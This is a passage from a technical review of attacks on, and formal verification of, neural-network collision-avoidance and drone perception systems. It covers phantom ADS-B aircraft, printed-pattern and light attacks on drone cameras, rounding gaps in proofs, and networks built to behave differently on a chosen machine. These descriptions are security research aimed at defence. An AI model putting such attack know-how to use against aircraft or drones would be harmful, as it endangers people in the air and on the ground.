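All these false signals enter the system before the tracker makes its estimate. A lookup table and a neural network both rely only on that estimate, so both respond to the phantom as if it were real. The attacks worked on the table used in the simulations and on the hand-written rules used in the laboratory unit.

The attacker also does not need an adversarial input, because a phantom aircraft on a collision course is an ordinary input and turning away from it is the correct response. A network proven to always turn away from an oncoming intruder will therefore also turn away from an oncoming phantom.

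The same gap affects proofs over whole encounters. Let *s* be the true situation and *ŝ* the one that the tracker reports. In the notation used for the vertical networks, *A*(*s*) is the set of advisories that are safe in situation *s*. A proof that the network *N* always chooses a safe advisory guarantees the first of these statements, while the aircraft's safety depends on the second:

$$N(\hat{s}) \in A(\hat{s}) \qquad\qquad N(\hat{s}) \in A(s)$$

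Suppose an intruder is on the right and a false broadcast places it on the left. A right turn is safe in the reported situation but takes the ownship towards the real aircraft. The proof remains valid because it does not cover the accuracy of the input.

A learned controller could still differ from the table in some situations, and an attacker who could place a phantom precisely might look for them. Tables have weak points too. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that the validation of ACAS X relies on ordinary encounters and does not cover flight paths crafted to exploit boundaries in the decision table.

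Neither radio study tested the turn logic of ACAS Xu. The intruder's direction matters much more for a turn than for a climb or descent, and in the attack that Smith and colleagues simulated, the phantom always appears in the direction of the transmitter. An attacker on the ground would therefore have less choice over which way a drone turns than over whether an airliner climbs or descends. For this reason alone, the published success rates may not apply to drones.

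### What additional sensors change

An unmanned aircraft needs radar and cameras to detect traffic without transponders. These sensors can also be a strong defence against phantoms, which produce no radar echo and no image, depending on how the system combines its sensors. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X selects the best source for each target and passes that source's data to the decision logic. An accurate-looking broadcast can therefore take precedence over a less precise radar track, unless a separate check has rejected the broadcast.

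In two flight-test campaigns in 2025, the avionics company Sagetech Avionics tested ACAS Xr, the closely related version for helicopters and air taxis, by shifting the positions in some of the intruder's ADS-B broadcasts. The system checked the broadcast positions against the results of its own interrogations. The company's *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* reports that the check usually worked as intended. In one encounter, for instance, it accepted a position that was wrong by 500 ft and rejected one that was wrong by 1,750 ft.

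However, the system accepted several positions that it should have rejected, and rejected some correct ones. It runs two separate checks and trusts a broadcast that passes either one. Several times it kept using a broadcast that had failed the check, even though direct interrogation may have been a better source. Sagetech recommends reviewing both rules.

The prototype also had a simpler antenna that could not measure direction, so it calculated direction from the ADS-B position. Such an antenna is much easier to fit to a small drone, but the system then lacks one of the few measurements that an attacker on the ground cannot easily falsify. Sagetech Avionics suggests examining whether direction measurements would have prevented some of the wrong decisions.

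Radar checks can be unreliable. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* describes 270 encounters flown with two ground radars and one onboard radar. One ground radar tracked the intruder about 75 per cent of the time on average, below the 95 per cent the standard requires. In one example its data reached the aircraft about three seconds late. The system sometimes showed a single intruder as two aircraft, one from radar and one from ADS-B.

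The radars were not fully independent of the radio signals either. Neither ground radar measured altitude, so the testers filled in the first radar's altitudes from ADS-B. The network that supplied the second radar's data sent ADS-B data instead of the radar track whenever ADS-B was available. Neither arrangement would expose a false altitude, and the second would also pass on a false position.

It therefore makes more sense to treat a missing radar echo as evidence that an aircraft is a phantom than to ignore every aircraft the radar does not detect. With a radar that misses the intruder a quarter of the time, ignoring undetected aircraft would remove real ones along with the phantoms, and failing to avoid a real aircraft is usually worse than an unnecessary turn. A missing echo should carry more weight the closer the supposed aircraft is and the better the radar's view.

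Cross-checks can also make a proof about the controller more useful. If the system reliably rejects any position that is wrong by more than a known amount, an engineer only has to prove that the aircraft stays safe for errors up to that amount. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can include bounded sensor errors. The ACAS Xr tests show two obstacles. The system accepted a 500 ft error, which is as large as the horizontal separation it must preserve, so the proof would need a wide margin. The proof would also cover only the encounters in which the check worked.

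## Attacks on cameras and depth sensors

Cameras can help expose phantom aircraft, but an attacker outside the aircraft can also use printed patterns, light or heat to fool the software that interprets the camera images.

### From an image to a manoeuvre

In vision-based detect and avoid, a detector searches each camera image for other aircraft, software then estimates their positions, and a controller such as VCAS selects an advisory.

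Small drones also have to avoid trees and walls, so many of them measure depth, the distance to whatever appears at each point of the image. A stereo camera does this with two lenses side by side. Software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, derive the distance *z* from similar triangles:

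$$z = \frac{f\,b}{p_l - p_r}$$

Here *f* is the focal length, *b* is the distance between the lenses, and *p*ₗ and *p*ᵣ are the point's horizontal positions in the two images. If the lenses are 12 cm apart and the focal length is 700 pixels, an object 12 m away shifts by 7 pixels between the images, and an object 1 m away shifts by 84. If the software matches the wrong pair of points and measures 84 pixels instead of 7, the drone brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

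Some newer drones use a neural network for the matching. The one in *Omni-IGN* (2026) produces usable depth even on surfaces with little texture, whereas conventional depth cameras often give incomplete readings. *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns depth images directly into flight commands. The system therefore has no explicit measurement of the gap that other software could check.

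### Why images give an attacker more room

In the earlier invented example, with a lead of 0.006 and slopes adding up to 0.3, an attacker had to shift all five inputs by 2 per cent of their range to change the advisory. For a network with *n* inputs, a lead of *g* and an average slope of *w*, the required shift is:

$$\delta = \frac{g}{n\,w}$$

A colour image of 200 by 360 pixels has 216,000 inputs. Even if the average slope were a thousand times smaller than in the example, a shift of 0.05 per cent would be enough. One step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is about 0.4 per cent, so nobody would see the change.

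However, the attacker has to control every pixel to make such a change. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) argues that this makes attacks on depth images impractical outside the laboratory. This objection holds for invisible changes, but most physical attacks make a large, visible change to part of the image. An attacker can also alter an image in far more ways than a distance, which can only be too long or too short. A tracker can also compare a distance with its value a second earlier.

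### Attacks that changed a drone's flight

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in the image and keeps its distance by holding the box at a constant size. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a pattern printed on it towards the drone. The tracking network then draws a smaller box inside the umbrella, and the drone flies closer to compensate. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone halves its distance.

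They flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what tracking software the drones used.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

A person can catch the drone with a net gun at 9 m, and at 0.5 m the drone is close enough to hit. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, and ten flights give only a rough success rate. The two drones that came within 0.5 m had started only 2 m away. According to DroneXL (2026), the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so its crashes are evidence of a weakness in target tracking, not obstacle avoidance.

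Xie and colleagues also report a 100 per cent success rate against tracking networks whose details they knew. In those tests, an experimenter carried the drone forward, instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. Only the two patterns that kept shrinking the box during the approach brought the drone within 0.5 m, and they did so from all seven starting distances.

Existing defences check whether a tracked box behaves as a person would. PercepGuard raised an alarm for 61 per cent of inputs with the basic pattern, but for only 3 per cent after the researchers adapted the pattern to evade it. VOGUES raised an alarm 52 per cent of the time against an adapted pattern, but 66 per cent of the time for an ordinary umbrella, so its alarms would not help an operator tell the two apart. Xie and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

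Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) mounted printed images on one drone and used it in real flights to lure another away from the person it was supposed to follow (*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*).

*DoubleStar* attacked a drone's obstacle avoidance directly. Zhou and colleagues aimed bright lights at the stereo cameras of a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, so the software matched two different patches of glare as if they were one object. They needed no access to the drone's software or images. The drone detected a false obstacle and stopped, although the pilot was still commanding it to fly forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off course when the attacker was about 7 m away.

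The attack produced false depth readings from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m during the day. The drone reacts only to obstacles that appear less than 6 m away. At the projectors' standard brightness, the attack could create a false obstacle within that range from up to 13 m away at night. Zhou and colleagues tried each light pattern three times per experiment, which is too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, but the drone was flying at only 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. The attack could fail at higher speeds or altitudes, or in daylight above 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than that, so the daytime results apply mainly to overcast weather or shade.

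### Attacks on the vision software alone

Many other studies show that an attack can fool a camera or a network but don't test how the vehicle responds. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks and conclude that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle. Other sensors may outweigh the false reading, or the tracker may discard an error that appears in only one image. A tracker can also help the attacker by filling the gaps in a false detection that comes and goes.

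*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on thermal cameras, which some drones use at night or in fog. Heat sources near the road reduced the average precision of pedestrian detectors by up to 50 per cent. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. The attacker needed to know how the camera processes heat but did not need access to the detector. The researchers' changes to the image processing cut the loss in average precision from 50 per cent to 4 per cent and removed every false obstacle in their outdoor tests. They did not test a flying drone, whose height and angle relative to the heat source would change much faster.

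In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) attacked software that works out a drone's position from camera images. A video projected on a screen 0.8 m from a real, stationary camera made the software calculate that the camera had moved by up to 252 m. In a simulated warehouse flight, a similar video made the drone fly about 70 m off its planned altitude. The simulated drone had no other sensor to correct the error, and the attacker had to know its route. Ebine and colleagues acknowledge that the drone must come very close to the video, which limits where the attack could work. They suggest adding laser or motion sensors.

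Several recent attacks make depth estimates wrong:

- In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a small scratch on the lens or its cover creates a streak of light that changes an object's estimated distance. The attacker has to reach the camera beforehand.
- Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from the depth map of a single-camera system.
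- *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a printed patch that works in physical tests on learned stereo systems.

Stereo cameras are harder to fool with a printed pattern because the pattern has to look right from two positions at once. *DepthVanish* found that an earlier patch failed against a real stereo camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) studied cars and likewise found that patches designed on flat images stop working under real stereo geometry. Its pattern covers the whole vehicle. An attacker could paint an aircraft similarly, but none of these experiments tested a detector for other aircraft.

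### From a missed aircraft to a near mid-air collision

Aircraft detectors also fail without an attacker. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an automated search for the weather, lighting and backgrounds in which AirTrack, a detector for distant aircraft, performs badly. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides 72,000 images from a flight simulator and a program that simulates whole encounters using a detector's output, to measure how such failures affect an encounter. Its detector has 11.2 million parameters, over 800 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

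One study compared a detector trained on the full range of conditions with one trained only on images from around Palo Alto, before 3 p.m. and with little cloud. Recall is the share of aircraft that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. All 8,640 simulated encounters would end in a near mid-air collision if the ownship did nothing.

| Training | Recall | Precision | Near mid-air collisions |
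|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 90.7% | 99.7% | 14.3% |
| Palo Alto only | 92.8% | 88.4% | 16.5% |

The Palo Alto detector found more of the aircraft in the test images, yet it led to about 190 more near mid-air collisions. Recall on single images is therefore a poor guide to safety, partly because it counts late and early detections equally. The detector trained on all conditions found 98 per cent of aircraft within 150 m but only 82 per cent of those beyond 500 m. In these encounters, the aircraft approach nearly head-on at 60 to 70 m/s each, so at 500 m they are about four to five seconds from meeting. Even the strengthened climb in VCAS needs about 4.3 seconds to gain 100 ft from level flight. The detector is therefore weakest at the distances where detection matters most. Based on the published distances, only about 1 per cent of the images show an aircraft more than 1,500 m away,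 roughly 11 to 16 seconds before the two would meet.

Missed detections also tend to occur together. If the detector missed 18 per cent of distant aircraft independently in each image, it would miss the same aircraft in five successive images only about once in 5,000 cases. But successive images show the aircraft against nearly the same background, so whatever hid it in one image will probably hide it in the next.

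Smyers and colleagues did not publish a rate for perfect detection with the same controller, so the detector may not account for all of the 14.3 per cent. But their test is too easy in one respect, because once the detector finds an intruder, the simulator gets the intruder's position by interrogating its transponder. The controller therefore never has to work with a distance estimated from an image. A drone most needs a camera to detect aircraft without transponders, which could not answer the interrogation.

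None of the 8,640 simulated encounters includes an attack. If an attacker could hide the intruder from the detector throughout, every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision, regardless of any proofs about the controller.

### Proofs with a model in place of the camera

A solver needs a precise set of inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all images that show, for example, an aircraft two metres left of a taxiway's centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones. The generator *g* takes the aircraft's state *s*, which consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error, and two further numbers *z* that account for other variation in the image. Joining it to the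 controller *N* gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A solver can then check whether the steering command is always in the safe set *A*(*s*):

$$\text{for every } s \in S,\; z \in Z:\quad N(g(s,z)) \in A(s)$$

The study used the joined network to analyse the aircraft's motion over a whole taxi run, as other tools do for an encounter. But it had to simplify the problem considerably. According to its successor, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier study reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. It also replaced the original generator, which imitates the camera, with a smaller network that imitates the generator, and the proof applies only to this smaller network.

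That successor added an emergency-braking benchmark but left 38 per cent of the starting conditions undecided in its greyscale version. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all of them, using the same generator and a combination of random testing and forward and backward analysis. They also settled over 80 per cent of the starting conditions in a colour version that nobody had analysed before. Both figures include conditions in which they found a failure as well as those they proved safe.

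Akinwande and colleagues also built a better substitute for the camera, a model whose inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. In a GAN, the numbers in *z* have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which weather or lighting conditions a proof for all *z* in a box covers. Their model reproduces unseen images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters, though it learned from simulated images, not real ones.

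If *h*(*s*, *ξ*) is the image that the real camera takes in state *s* under conditions *ξ*, the proof carries over to the real system when:

$$h(s,\xi) \in g(s,Z) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } \xi$$

It would also be enough for the controller to respond to each real image as it does to some generated one. Accuracy on a sample of test images supports this assumption but can't establish it for every image. An attacker can violate it, because an image generator trained on ordinary scenes has no setting that reproduces the effect of a printed pattern, a scratched lens or a projector aimed at the camera. An engineer could cover a known attack by adding its possible positions and brightness to *z*, but the proof still wouldn't cover any pattern the engineer had not modelled.

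## Where a proof and the flying software can differ

Even with perfect sensors, a proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft. Most solvers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds its results. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this difference the implementation gap. The solver is also a program with its own rounding errors and bugs.

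### One sum with two answers

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 (2²⁴) exactly but not 16,777,217. Suppose that a network orders a turn when this sum is greater than 0.5:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

A computer that evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, subtracts 2²⁴ and gets 0, so it orders no turn. If it subtracts first, it gets 1 and orders the turn. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use similar sums to explain why a network can behave differently on different machines. On hardware that splits the work between parallel processors, the order of operations can change from one run to the next.

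The errors are normally much smaller. A typical hidden unit in an ACAS Xu network adds about 50 products, and single-precision rounding changes the total by at most about three millionths of the combined size of the terms. Later layers can magnify that error. The ReLU adds no rounding error, because it returns either its input or zero.

Some other activation functions do add errors. SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), should never fall as *x* rises, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003.

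Errors this small can change an advisory only where two scores are nearly equal, but such a change is enough to invalidate a proof about a whole encounter if the proof covered only one of the two advisories. This is probably why NNV and nnenum disagreed about the tail chase. A forward analysis could allow for rounding by tracing both advisories whenever their scores differ by less than the largest possible error.

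### Networks that misled the solvers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding could invalidate proofs about ordinary trained networks. They used two image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete solver based on mixed-integer programming. They took 64 images that had been verified as robust with MIPVerify and dimmed each one until it only just passed verification. They then searched for a permitted change to each dimmed image that altered the actual program's classification.

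Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five ways of running the same network, all included in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the solver had ruled out. The fastest of the three GPU methods, which also rounds least accurately, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most resistant method failed in eight. These are not error rates for ordinary proofs, because they moved each image to the edge of what the solver would accept.

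CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original images robust on one of the two networks but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN fail. CROWN verified it as robust, but they found counterexamples under all five ways of running the network.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead targeted numerical errors inside the solver's optimisation software. Szász and colleagues note that solvers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness, but their attack works even if the solver makes no numerical errors. They built networks containing calculations that, like the sum above, depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic. The result can reveal where the network is running and trigger different behaviour there. The network is harmless as a mathematical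 function, so a correct proof of its safety exists, but it misbehaves on the chosen machine. All the solvers they tested were vulnerable.

An attacker would have to supply the network and know a lot about the computer that will run it. This is a plausible threat if a manufacturer buys a trained network from an outside developer and relies on a proof to accept it. There is no sign of such a trap in the public ACAS Xu networks, where accidental rounding near a boundary is the more realistic concern.

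### Closing the gap for a small network

One remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example that the best advisory wins by a margin. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing by itself, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. But an engineer who knows a network's weights can calculate a limit on its error and choose the margin accordingly. The calculation has to match the program in use, since faster ways of multiplying matrices round differently.

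The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to run on one ordinary processor with their operations in a fixed order, which removes most of the difficulty. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds on the rounded result if it follows the order of operations that produces the extreme values. A solver can do this when the program has only one order. However, interval bounds are loose, and faster solvers often merge several layers into one calculation, which changes the rounding.

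Bak and Tran's quantised controller avoids most of the problem in another way, because their proof used the advisories the network gave when they ran it. An aircraft that stored those advisories, or ran exactly the same calculation, would make the same decisions as the controller in the proof.

Whole-number arithmetic is another option. If every weight and value is a multiple of a fixed step that is large compared with any possible error, the program can eliminate the error by rounding its result to the nearest step. Jia and Rinard suggest such quantised networks, although researchers know less about training and verifying them.

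The most direct approach is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools that do this for ordinary software. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 cases written in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each case in advance because they had either built it in or tried every input.

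On average, the tools answered correctly in 11 per cent of cases, wrongly in 3 per cent and not at all in about 86 per cent, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, while an ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers. Supplying code for missing mathematical functions hardly helped. Most of the tools had improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, so the results may partly reflect how little their developers had considered neural networks.

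### What a penalty means

The annual solver competition also tests whether the tools can be trusted. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

A penalty can therefore mean that the tool reported a proof of a property for which another tool found a valid counterexample, which is the dangerous mistake. It can also mean that the tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, which is a false alarm or a fault in its output.

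In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because loosening the limits changes the problem. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output also met its conditions exactly, the counterexample counted against any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output missed them by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools. This makes the decision repeatable, but it does not show what the network would output without rounding, because the reference software also rounds.

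Three tools received penalties on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties. Comparing each penalized answer with the other tools' answers gives a good idea of what went wrong.

| Tool | Penalties | Affected queries | Probable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1 | Property 2 on one network, where it is false | False proof or invalid counterexample |
| ACT | 3 | Properties 5, 9 and 10, all true | Reported violations that do not exist |
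| Agate | 46 | False properties only | Correct verdict with an invalid counterexample |

Agate's total is probably the least serious, although it looks alarming. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples, and has since fixed the bug. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, raised three false alarms, which would waste an engineer's time but would not make an unsafe network look safe.

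The published results do not specify which kind of mistake led to nnenum's single penalty, so it could be the more serious kind. Researchers also used nnenum for the ten whole-encounter proofs and the proofs about vertical networks. One wrong answer in 2026 does not overturn those proofs, since the developers had changed the tool after the proofs were done and NNV independently proved the same ten encounters, but it is a good reason to check important results with a second tool.

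### What the competition cannot detect

A tool is penalized for a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as proved and received no penalties. All 115 results were correct, but SobolBox relies on sampling, which could not guarantee that they were.

The same problem arises with ACT's results on another benchmark, where it reported proofs for all 200 queries about two image classifiers. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The competition results don't show which, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples.

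SoundnessBench addresses this weakness with artificial networks, some of which have counterexamples that the usual gradient searches are unlikely to find. A tool that assumes a property is true because its search found no counterexample should give wrong answers on those networks.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
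| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

The penalties again count false proofs and invalid counterexamples together. The competition did not yet check results against the hidden counterexamples, so a false proof was penalised only if another tool found a counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using known answers in future.

Another set, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from logic problems with known answers. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on the set's 100 queries, although the bounds it uses are sound in exact arithmetic. Rounding is a likely cause, because a valid counterexample requires one of the outputs to be at most zero, with no tolerance.

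### A solver written largely by AI

Vibecheck is named after "vibe coding", which means telling an AI model what a program should do and letting it write the code. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They describe its GPU-based branch-and-bound method as "maybe new".

In the competition's regular track, Vibecheck answered 3,108 of 3,373 queries correctly and was one of only five tools to receive no penalties. It came second with 2,279 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,814. Both of Vibecheck's developers also worked on that year's version of nnenum, an older tool, which received 58 penalties. Who or what wrote a solver's code is evidently a poor predictor of how many mistakes the solver makes.

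Still, the 3,108 correct answers are weaker evidence of soundness than they may appear. Of these, 1,161 were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The other 1,947 were proofs, and the competition established only that no other tool had refuted them. The tools also share methods and sometimes code, so some agreement between them is expected. SuperSimple, for example, uses a library from the developers of α,β-CROWN.

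SoundnessBench is the more demanding test. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of its 60 properties, and Vibecheck reported none of those 45 as proved. That is a good result, but a tool that wrongly reported a proof in 6 per cent of such cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in 45. An engineer who needs a much lower error rate would have to inspect Vibecheck's code or check its individual proofs, as with a solver written by hand. Aviation has its own rules for qualifying such tools.

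### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a solver finds that none exists, it usually reports that result without any supporting evidence. A proof certificate records the reasoning behind the result in a form that a much simpler program can check, so users have to trust only the checker and not the solver.

Certificates for ReLU networks can use Farkas' lemma. Once the solver has fixed each unit as active or inactive, the query is a list of linear inequalities. If no values satisfy them all, the lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the inequalities is an obvious contradiction. The certificate lists the weights used in that sum.

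The earlier subtraction network can serve as an example. Call the outputs of its two hidden units *a* and *b*. In the branch where both are active, each equals *x*, and a violation would require *a* − *b* to exceed 0.25:

$$a - x \le 0, \qquad x - b \le 0, \qquad b - a < -0.25$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 < −0.25, which is impossible, so the certificate for this branch is the weights 1, 1 and 1. The checker does the addition, repeats it for the other branches, and confirms that the branches cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the weights or chose the splits.

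Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used the theorem prover Imandra to build an independent checker for certificates from Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal of the competition. These certificates would resolve cases such as nnenum's penalty on property 2, because a false proof would fail the check.

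The size of a certificate depends on how many branches the solver needed. In the image-classifier test described earlier, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 subproblems per query. If each split creates two subproblems, about half of the total are final branches, so a certificate would need around 100,000 lists of weights. A solver that uses rounded arithmetic may also produce weights that narrowly fail an exact check. Certificates are more practical for ACAS Xu properties that need few splits.

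A valid certificate rules out a wrong result caused by bugs or rounding errors in the solver. It still applies only to the ideal network, so it does not cover rounding in the aircraft's computer.

### Proofs that allow for altered weights

The network on the aircraft may also stop matching the one in the proof because radiation or a hardware fault can flip a bit in memory and change a weight. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. For a single-precision weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

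A proof can allow for small changes by treating the weights as uncertain. If *W* stands for the original weights and *W′* for the altered ones, the property becomes:

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } W' \text{ with } |W' - W| \le \delta:\quad N_{W'}(x) \in Y$$

This is harder than the usual query because the weight and the input are both uncertain, and the solver has to multiply them. The result is no longer linear, even when every ReLU is fixed. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV can now handle altered weights, using methods that Zubair and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026.

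Such a proof covers rounding of the stored weights and flips in their lowest bits, but no useful δ could cover a flip that makes a weight jump to 10³⁸. An engineer could instead check every network that a single flip could produce. One ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters of 32 bits each, which gives 425,760 possible flips. At two seconds per query, checking one property on all of them would take about ten days on one machine. Detecting the fault would be simpler, for example with error-correcting memory or by regularly comparing the stored weights with a known checksum.

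Memory faults can also corrupt a lookup table, but a flipped bit there alters one score, which affects only situations near that grid point. In a network, a single flipped bit in a weight can change the advisories over much of the input range.

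## Controllers built to catch the network's errors

Engineers who cannot prove that a network makes no mistakes can still design a controller that limits the harm from those mistakes. They can find every mistake before flight and store the correct outputs alongside the network, or they can check each output during flight and switch to a simpler controller if the output seems dangerous.

### How a Safety Net works

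A Safety Net pairs a network with part of the lookup table it imitates. Engineers build it on the ground in three steps:

1. They train the network on every situation in the table.
2. They run the trained network on each of those situations and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the situation and the table's advisory.

In flight, the software first searches the store for the current situation. If it finds the situation there, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

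The developers of a Safety Net don't hold back examples to test the network on new ones, as developers normally do, because they want it to memorise a fixed list. A less accurate network needs a larger store of corrections, but the controller still gives the table's advisory in every listed situation.

### Agreement over boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed the first Safety Net, for ACAS Xu's turn logic. They compared the network with the table over continuous regions. The table's grid points divide the input space into boxes, with a grid point at each corner. For each box *B*, a solver checked that:

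$$N(B) \subseteq L(B)$$

*N*(*B*) is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box *B*, and *L*(*B*) is the set the table gives at the box's corners. If the table gives a weak left turn at every corner, the network must give a weak left turn throughout the box. If the table gives a weak left turn at some corners and "clear of conflict" at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside. The store holds the boxes where *N*(*B*) includes an advisory that is not in *L*(*B*).

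The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by assuming that the aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool based on linear bounds, which took about 15 minutes. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then needed two to three days for the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided, and at that rate the full space would have taken centuries.

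Christensen and colleagues summarise the two best designs as follows.

| Network design | Agreement with the table | Size of networks | Size of stored entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 50 units | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Layers that get narrower | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

At distances above 10,000 ft, a program could agree with the table about 95 per cent of the time simply by always answering "clear of conflict", because that is the table's advisory in about 95 per cent of situations there. The networks agreed with the table less often when the aircraft were close together.

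The published network sizes are also puzzling. Christensen and colleagues attribute them to large networks, but the 45 public ACAS Xu networks also have layers of 50 units and take up only about 2.4 MB in total. Over 2,000 such networks would fit in 122 MB, so the published figure probably includes something else or is wrong.

### Agreement at grid points

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general file format for storing a network's known errors. In June 2026, Christensen and colleagues released complete Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS. They compared the networks with the tables only at the grid points, so they had to run the networks but didn't need a solver.

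The first tests covered 120 network designs, each trained five times. The designs had two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units, with ReLU, LeakyReLU or GELU activation functions. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 ReLUs generally worked best. Small networks made at least ten times fewer errors when trained to predict only the best advisory instead of the score of every advisory.

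| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is 1,048,576 bytes. The HCAS total follows from the design. Each network has three inputs, three hidden layers and five outputs, which gives this many parameters:

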